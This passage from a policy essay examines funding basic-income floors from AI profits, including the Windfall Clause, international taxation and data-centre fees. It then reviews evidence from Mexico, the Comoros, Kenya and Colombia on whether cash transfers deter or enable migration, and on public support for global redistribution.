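Nayebi also finds that a monopoly makes a basic income easier to fund than strong competition does, because higher prices mean more profit to tax. Foreign customers would pay those prices too, and unless they shared in the dividend, they would help fund a basic income for Americans.

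The $3.1 trillion that would give every American adult $12,000 would come to about $380 per person if shared worldwide. That would still matter in a poor country. Where prices are 40 percent of American ones, $380 buys what $950 would buy in the United States, which is above the extreme poverty line.

### The Windfall Clause and its successors

The best-known plan for sharing AI profits internationally, GovAI's *The Windfall Clause*, relies on companies rather than governments. It proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. The original 2020 report gave example rates of 1 percent on a company's profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world GDP, 20 percent on those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on those above 10 percent.

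With world GDP at $110 trillion, companies would owe:

| Yearly profit | Share of world GDP | Donation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.09% | $0 |
| $200 billion | 0.18% | $0.9 billion |
| $1.1 trillion | 1% | $9.9 billion |
| $2.2 trillion | 2% | $230 billion |

Under the clause, a single company making $2.2 trillion a year would cover three quarters of the cost of ending extreme poverty. No company makes close to that, and the clause would raise almost nothing until one did. It would also raise little if AI profits were enormous in total but spread over many companies. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published the report, described the clause as a plan for unlikely but extreme outcomes.

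Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, thinks the original clause is too weak. Companies can move, hide or reinvest their profits to stay below a threshold. She discusses several alternatives:

- A public fund could hold shares in AI companies and their suppliers, which are harder to conceal than profits. It would have to buy them early and guess which companies will succeed.
- AI providers could require large customers that replace many workers to pay into a global fund. Any provider that dropped the requirement would attract customers from the rest.
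- Governments could tax AI profits or other capital income and send part of the money to an international fund.

The Future of Life Institute, which has backed the Windfall Trust, describes a fund in which everyone on earth would have a share from birth. Yelizarova would start with an income floor for the poorest communities and raise it as money came in. She also warns against letting people sell their stakes too easily. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, many sold them cheaply because they needed cash and did not understand what the vouchers were worth, and a few buyers became very rich.

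Valenti's *The Intelligence Dividend* proposes starting at once with a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on the electricity that large AI data centres use. Electricity use is easy to measure and hard to relocate through accounting. But even if the fee were $5 and covered 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than twice what all the world's data centres used in 2024, it would raise only $5 billion a year, which could set up a fund but not pay for an income floor.

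### Who could tax the profits, and why they would agree

American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so the United States is best placed to tax the profits, but the plans there are national. The *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* cites OpenAI's proposed fund for citizens and Anthropic's support for national wealth funds with stakes in AI, neither of which would pay people abroad.

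Other countries could try to tax the profits that AI companies make from their residents. A companion to the global minimum tax would have given them part of the taxing rights over the largest multinationals, but it never came into force. Countries have now asked the OECD for a plan to continue this work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports that some governments support a United Nations convention that would require members to renegotiate their tax treaties. The United States walked out of the UN talks in February 2025, and it would not have to share its tax revenue under a treaty it has not joined.

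A government with AI wealth might still agree to share some of it. Yelizarova suggests that if AI destroys enough jobs, rich countries may need to support spending elsewhere to keep their own companies in business. This is a weak reason to give money away, since a country gets back only part of what foreigners spend. She also proposes a bargain in which AI companies pay a dividend in return for broad exemptions from copyright law. Countries that supply chips, minerals, energy or large markets could also demand a share, but the poorest countries have the least to bargain with.

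Uncertainty about who will win the AI race may be a better reason for a sharing agreement. A country or company that does not know whether it will win can treat the agreement as insurance, paying if it wins and receiving money if it loses. The Windfall Clause therefore calls for commitments before anyone has made the profits. The insurance is worth less to a country that already expects to win, so the American lead in computing power suggests that the best time for an agreement may be passing.

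The dispute over the global minimum tax shows how hard it would be to impose a harmonised income floor. The tax required the United States only to let other countries collect what American companies had not paid, not to send any money abroad. The United States still won an exemption from much of it, and The Fiscal Times' *Global Minimum Tax Deal Wins Approval, With Exemptions for US* (2026) reports that leading members of Congress threatened to retaliate against countries that were slow to apply the exemption.

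## Whether harmonised floors would reduce migration and backlash

Supporters of harmonised income floors could argue that rich countries would get fewer migrants and less political conflict over migration in return for funding them. This would require that a floor in origin countries reduce emigration, that lower migration calm voters, and that paying people abroad not cause a backlash of its own.

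### Money to stay and money to leave

An income floor gives people more reason to stay in their home country, but it also gives them money for the journey abroad. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the payment and on whether it is portable, so that people keep it after they leave, or place-bound, so that they lose it.

Take a woman who would be $2,000 a year better off abroad, after counting every cost of moving. The journey costs $800 and she has saved $500, so she stays. Suppose she now receives a yearly payment and saves the first one:

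| Yearly payment | If it is place-bound | If it is portable |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cannot afford to leave | Cannot afford to leave |
| $400 | Gains $1,600 a year by leaving, and goes | Gains $2,000 a year by leaving, and goes |
| $2,500 | Loses $500 a year by leaving, and stays | Gains $2,000 a year by leaving, and goes |

If a payment is available only to people living in the home country, a small one helps a potential migrant leave, while a large one keeps her at home. A portable payment helps her leave whatever its size, because she still receives it after she moves.

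A common fund that pays everyone the same dividend works like a portable payment. Nobody would need to move to get a higher basic income, as Glover and Howard point out in *A Carrot, Not a Stick*, but people could still move for higher wages. How much the fund reduces migration depends on what the rich country would otherwise have done. If it would have paid $1,000 to its own residents only, sharing the payment removes a $1,000 incentive to move there. If it would have paid nobody, the common dividend leaves the gain from moving unchanged and helps people afford the journey. If it adds a national dividend of $20,000 to the common one, people elsewhere could still gain $20,000 by moving there and qualifying.

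### Mexico and the Comoros

Mexico's anti-poverty programme Oportunidades, originally called Progresa, paid poor rural families, partly on condition that their children went to school. Families kept the payment if a member moved away. The government introduced the programme first in 320 villages, chosen at random from 506. *Migration and Financial Constraints* (Angelucci, 2013) found that within six months of the first payments, the rate of labour migration to the United States among eligible people was 1.1 percent, compared with 0.7 percent without the programme.

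Families spent most of the money on living costs, so few can have paid for a journey directly from it. But borrowing and migration rose together, and Angelucci infers that some families used the promise of at least two years' payments as security for a loan. A smuggler charged $250 to $1,500 at the time, and an unskilled worker could earn about seven times as much in the United States, after adjusting for prices. Most of the new migrants came from households that would otherwise have had nobody in the United States. Migration within Mexico, which costs much less, did not change. A permanent income floor would be better security than a two-year programme.

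The same programme also kept some people at home. A woman from the household had to be present to collect the money, and in the first year fewer people left to join relatives in the United States. Women usually made that journey to follow a husband. School-age children also migrated less because they had to attend school.

The longer-term effects are mixed. Araujo and Macours found that 20 years later, people who had benefited more from the programme while at school earned more and were more likely to have moved, including abroad. Goerlach, who also used the experiment, found that higher household earnings in Mexico lead to more but shorter trips abroad. More people could therefore arrive each year without an equal rise in the number living in the United States.

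The Comoros, a poor island state off East Africa, provide a more direct test. The neighbouring island of Mayotte belongs to France and has about ten times the GDP per person. Most Comorian migrants reach it illegally in small fishing boats, and thousands have died on the way. A place on a boat costs between $230 and $1,150, while the median person in the study consumed about $460 worth of goods a year.

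In *Cash Transfers and Migration*, Gazeaud, Mvukiyehe and Sterck followed 2,272 poor households in 62 villages. A lottery decided which of them could earn money from public works such as planting trees, at $2.30 for a four-hour day. By the follow-up survey in 2018, participating households had received between $140 and $320. Among households that won the lottery, 10.8 percent had a member who had moved to Mayotte and was still there, compared with 7.8 percent of those that lost. The 3-point difference is statistically significant but imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 5.5 points. Including people who had gone and come back, willingly or not, raises the difference to 3.6 points.

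The programme had the most effect on households with little savings, as one would expect if lack of money had been holding them back. It also had more effect on cautious households, perhaps because extra income made them more willing to risk a dangerous journey. Debt did not change, so people seem to have relied on savings and relatives, whereas some Mexicans borrowed.

To receive the payment, someone in the household had to stay in the Comoros and do the work, but each household could choose who. Most chose a woman, often an older one with no plans to leave, so a younger relative could migrate without the household losing the payment.

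### When payments keep people at home

*Do Cash Transfers Deter Migration?* (Clemens, 2022) reviews cash transfer programmes and concludes that the payments usually raise emigration. They can reduce it if people lose the money when they leave, if this rule applies to the family member most likely to go, and if the payments continue for as long as the reduction is meant to last. Programmes in Honduras and Nicaragua that encouraged schooling and health care had raised emigration eight to ten years later. India's rural job guarantee, which offers up to 100 days of paid local work a year, reduced migration to richer regions.

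This rule fits the results, but Clemens derived it from a few programmes, and the Indian evidence concerns moves within one country. Adhikari and Gentilini (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go*, found only 10 relevant studies among 269 papers. They similarly distinguished place-based programmes that discourage migration from programmes that make it affordable.

A permanent income floor that a poor country paid to each resident could meet all three conditions, provided officials could tell who had left. A payment to households would meet them less well, because relatives could keep collecting it after someone left. A global dividend paid directly to individuals wherever they live would not meet the first condition.

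### Newer results from Kenya and Colombia

The closest test of a long-term basic income is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages $0.75 a day for 12 years. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compares these villages with 80 that received the same payment for two years, 71 where each adult received about $500 at once, and 100 that received nothing. Recipients keep their payments if they leave their household.

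After about two years, the long-term payment had made no detectable difference to how many people moved away. Migration by adults averaged 0.20 per household in the comparison villages, and the estimated change was close to zero. But the results do not separate moves abroad from moves within Kenya, which are cheaper, and a payment of about $270 a year would cover only a small part of the cost of reaching a rich country. The results also cover only the first two years of a promised 12 years of payments.

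The payments attracted people to some villages. Where adults had received a lump sum, the number of households grew by about eight, or 13 percent, although newcomers could not get the money. The long-term villages gained about four households, but this increase was not statistically significant. Businesses had expanded and wages had generally risen, which probably made the villages more attractive. Alaska's dividend may have had a similar effect. Glover and Howard quote a rough estimate that recipients' spending created 10,000 jobs and brought in 15,000 to 20,000 more residents. A country that excludes newcomers from its dividend may therefore still attract them through the jobs the dividend creates.

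Evidence from Colombia suggests that cash aid reduces emigration. The ADN Dignidad aid programme gave Venezuelan migrants and returning Colombians $77 a month for up to six months, and advice on matters such as legal status. Celhay, Held and Martinez (2025), in *Effects of the ADN Dignidad cash transfer program for food security*, followed about 4,300 applicants and compared those just above and below the eligibility cutoff. Over 26 months, 3.9 percent of those without the payment left Colombia. The researchers estimate that the payment lowered this by 3.5 percentage points, and suggest that it helped families settle.

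That is surprisingly large, because it means that at most $462 prevented nearly all onward migration. The estimate comes from fitting a curve to the data, and fitting a straight line gives a smaller one that is not statistically significant. Celhay and colleagues also could not reach 32 percent of households in the second survey. If all of those households had left the country, the payment would have reduced migration by only 7 percent, which is not statistically significant either. The results do not suggest that the payment increased emigration, but they are weak evidence that it nearly stopped onward migration.

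These are the main results side by side:

| Programme | Payment | What happens when someone leaves | Effect on migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Monthly support for poor families | The family keeps it | Labour migration to the US up from 0.7% to 1.1% of eligible people |
| Comoros | Up to $320 for public work | The family keeps it if someone else works | Households with a migrant in Mayotte up from 7.8% to 10.8% |
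| Kenya | $0.75 a day per adult for 12 years | The individual keeps it | No detectable change after two years |
| Colombia | $77 a month for up to six months | It ends within months anyway | Down by 3.5 points from 3.9%, but very uncertain |
| India | Up to 100 days' paid work a year | It stops | Less migration to richer regions of India |

### Larger payments and fewer jobs

All these payments were small compared with the income people could gain by moving. In the Comoros, the payments totalled at most $320, while the gap in GDP per person between the islands was nearly $12,000 a year. The payments tested therefore resemble the $400 payment in the example above. Nobody has tested a place-bound payment large enough to outweigh the gain from moving to a rich country.

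Harmonised floors would have a better chance of reducing migration if AI had removed most jobs in rich countries. In the earlier example where most low-skill jobs had gone, a migrant could expect less from wages abroad than from staying at home, and only the basic income of $30,000 made moving worthwhile, by a margin of $3,000. A place-bound floor of a little over $3,000 at home would reverse that decision. People with lower incomes at home or lower moving costs would need a higher floor to stay. If both countries paid the same amount, the migrant in the example would have no financial reason to move.

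The disappointing results from today's economy may understate what floors could do in an economy where most people live on transfers. But the rich country would have to narrow the gap between what it paid at home and what people received abroad. A token payment abroad would do little to offset the pull of a large national dividend, and people in the poorest countries might use it mainly to migrate.

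### A basic income for North America

Glover and Howard developed the idea of a shared basic income as migration policy during the 2013 debate over US immigration reform. They considered paying $1,000 a year to everyone in the United States, Canada and Mexico. This would have more than doubled the incomes of the 5.1 million Mexicans living on less than $2 a day.

They recognise that a small payment might backfire by covering a smuggler's fee, so they would set it high enough for a poor person to live decently, invest and stay. They do not say whether $1,000 would be enough in Mexico, and they propose adjusting the scheme after seeing how it affects migration. That would be risky for a government that had promised fewer arrivals, since labour migration rose within months in the earlier Mexican experiment.

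The gross cost of the basic income would be $469 billion a year. Glover and Howard suggest that the net cost might be a tenth of that, because taxes would recover the money from people who did not need it. They compare this with the more than $40 billion the Senate was considering for border security. The comparison makes the basic income look cheaper than it is, because its cost would recur every year, while the border money was a total for several years.

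A tenth also looks low, because Mexico had about a quarter of the region's people but only about 6 percent of its income. If all three countries paid for the scheme with a tax at the same rate, Mexico would receive about $117 billion and contribute about $30 billion. The net transfer to Mexico alone would be nearly a fifth of the gross cost. To bring that down to a tenth, governments would have to recover much of the payment from better-off Mexicans too.

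The proposal has other advantages for migration policy. People living in the United States illegally would have a reason to register, because they could not otherwise claim the money there. The government could also track temporary workers more easily. But a generous payment in Mexico might attract people from countries further south, as Glover and Howard acknowledge. They suggest a long waiting period for newcomers until more countries can join. A regional floor would thus recreate migration pressure at its outer border.

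### Whether fewer arrivals would calm voters

Even if floors did reduce migration, voters might not notice for years. If immigrants made up 10 percent of a country's population and new arrivals added half a percentage point a year, a floor abroad that cut arrivals by a fifth would lower the immigrant share by only half a point after five years. Few people would be likely to notice that difference, given that Americans in the six-country survey overestimated the share of legal immigrants by 26 points.

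A small floor might raise migration at first and lower it only later, if at all. In the meantime, voters would see their government sending money abroad while more people arrived, which could worsen the backlash.

Income floors also have less influence on asylum seekers, who are among the arrivals that affect elections most. British voters moved to the right where the government housed asylum seekers, and an income floor gives little protection to someone fleeing war or persecution. A floor might help refugees settle in a neighbouring country, as the Colombian payments may have done, but it would have to cover refugees there as well as citizens.

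Fewer arrivals would probably reduce anti-immigration voting more than welfare chauvinism. Glover and Howard hope that a shared basic income would also make poor Americans more secure and therefore less hostile to migrants. That is plausible, but $1,000 a year would not protect many people from the effects of losing a job.

### Public support for paying people abroad

Surveys suggest that many people in rich countries would accept global redistribution. The economists Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries, then questioned 8,000 people in the United States and four European countries in more detail. They asked about a worldwide limit on carbon emissions whose proceeds would fund a small basic income for everyone on earth. About three quarters of the Europeans and just over half of the Americans supported it, although the economists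 told the Americans that a typical American would lose about $85 a month.

Fabre and his colleagues checked whether people were only trying to appear generous. In one test, respondents said how many policies on a list they supported without revealing which ones, and the results showed no sign that they had exaggerated their support. Majorities were also willing to sign a real petition for the scheme. The researchers conclude that public opinion does not keep such policies off the agenda.

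Governments have meanwhile been cutting aid. In 2025 the United States cancelled more than four fifths of the programmes run by its aid agency, USAID, and then closed the agency. Britain decided to reduce aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. Germany and France reduced their aid budgets in both 2025 and 2026.

USAID had funded the Colombian payments, but it had closed by the time Celhay and colleagues reported in July 2025 that the payments might have reduced migration. Although the US government wanted less migration, such evidence did not lead it to protect aid.

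Several things could explain the gap between stated support and policy. Most people who support global redistribution do not base their vote on it, and the people who would benefit cannot vote in rich countries. A survey can also describe a scheme with clear rules and every country taking part, whereas a real government has to find the money in a budget that also pays for hospitals and defence, often without knowing whether other countries will contribute.

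Many voters also overestimate how much their country already spends on foreign aid. In polls by KFF, an American health research organisation, people have guessed on average that aid takes up about a quarter of the US federal budget, when the true share has been about 1 percent. When KFF gave people the correct figure in early 2025, the share who thought the country spent too much on aid fell by more than 20 percentage points. But a harmonised floor could cost far more than existing aid, so correcting this mistake would not necessarily win support for a floor.

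Support might also weaken during a political campaign. In the Norwegian experiments, support for a national basic income was sensitive to arguments about immigrants. Opponents of a shared AI dividend would also have a simple argument, because in the earlier two-country example, residents of the richer country would receive $1,000 each if it shared its AI profits and $2,000 if it did not.

A shared fund might still last longer than ordinary aid if it also paid people at home. Alaskans came to regard their dividend as a permanent entitlement, and Glover and Howard argue that it is harder to portray recipients as freeloaders when everyone receives the money. They also want richer Mexicans to help pay for the North American scheme, so that Americans would not see it as a gift from their taxpayers alone. Fabre and his colleagues' results suggest that a backlash against a shared fund could be avoided,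 but the aid cuts show how easily governments can withdraw money from people abroad.

### Comparing floors with other policies

A government worried about migration has several alternatives to an income floor abroad:

| Policy | Migration | Backlash at home | Poverty abroad | Cost to the rich country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised floor | Uncertain, and may rise at first if the floor is low | Could provoke opposition to paying foreigners | Direct and widespread reduction | High and permanent |
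| Residence requirement | Weakens the attraction of benefits, especially for short stays | May reduce opposition to admitting newcomers | No reduction | Saves money on benefits |
| Legal work routes | More legal arrivals, perhaps fewer illegal ones | Depends on how voters see the workers | Large gains for migrants and their families | Low while migrants have jobs |
| Investment and AI access in origin countries | Disputed | Probably less visible than cash payments | Depends on whether poor people benefit | Flexible |

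A residence requirement is the easiest and quickest way to stop a national dividend from attracting migrants, because one government can introduce it without an agreement with any other. But it does nothing about wages or danger in the origin country, and it leaves newcomers poorer, as reduced benefits did for refugees in Denmark.

Legal work routes can raise incomes far more per person than a floor can. In the two-country example, a median earner who moved from the poorer country to the richer one would gain $48,000 a year, as much as 48 people would receive from a $1,000 dividend. John Gibson and David McKenzie found that New Zealand's seasonal work programme raised income per person by more than 30 percent in participating households in Tonga and Vanuatu. Only families who send a worker benefit directly. Workers may also face abuse by employers, fraud by middlemen and the strain of separation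 from family, according to VoxDev, a website on development economics.

This option would not reduce total migration, but it could replace some dangerous and illegal journeys with legal ones. Nearly 70 percent of foreign-born farm workers in the United States were there illegally when Glover and Howard wrote, which suggests there were far fewer visas than jobs. If AI took over much of that work, fewer jobs would be on offer, and the people who most needed income would have no way to get it.

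Investment and access to AI could raise incomes in origin countries without a permanent transfer. A translation tool or a better electricity supply can also help people whom a cash programme misses. The effect on migration is as uncertain as that of cash, because researchers disagree about whether emigration rises as poor countries develop. People who cannot work would gain little directly, and the profits might still go to foreign owners.

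If a country only wants to limit migration, a residence requirement is a better choice than a harmonised floor. It costs less, and the evidence that a modest floor would reduce migration at all is weak. Legal work routes and investment are stronger options than a floor for letting poorer people share in the wealth, though a country could use either and still pay for a floor.

### The case from poverty

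The strongest argument for an income floor is that it makes very poor people less poor, whether or not they migrate. In the Kenyan villages with a long-term basic income, households consumed about 10 percent more food. The share of respondents with symptoms that suggested depression was 8 percentage points lower than the 47 percent in the comparison villages. People worked about as many hours in total as before, but did less paid farm work and more work in their own businesses. The number of businesses outside farming rose by about a quarter.

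Two of the five researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, which made the payments, but the team announced its main measures in advance and the villages were chosen at random. GiveDirectly also reports, from its own review of randomised studies, that cash recipients are more financially stable a decade later and that their children are better off.

Despite these benefits, a permanent floor may not be the best way to spend the money. In Kenya, a lump sum had helped local businesses at least as much as long-term payments by the time the two were compared, and it committed the charity to far less spending. But the lump sum lowered the share of people with signs of depression by only 4 percentage points, perhaps because recipients had no further payments to rely on. A floor also reaches people who have no business to invest in and cannot work, and it continues when they fall ill or a harvest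 fails.

Emigration can be part of the benefit. In Honduras, the cash programme improved children's schooling and nutrition, and some of them later moved to the United States, where they could earn much more. Clemens counts this as a success. A government that justified the payments as a way to keep Hondurans at home would have had to count it as a failure, and might have ended a programme that was helping them.
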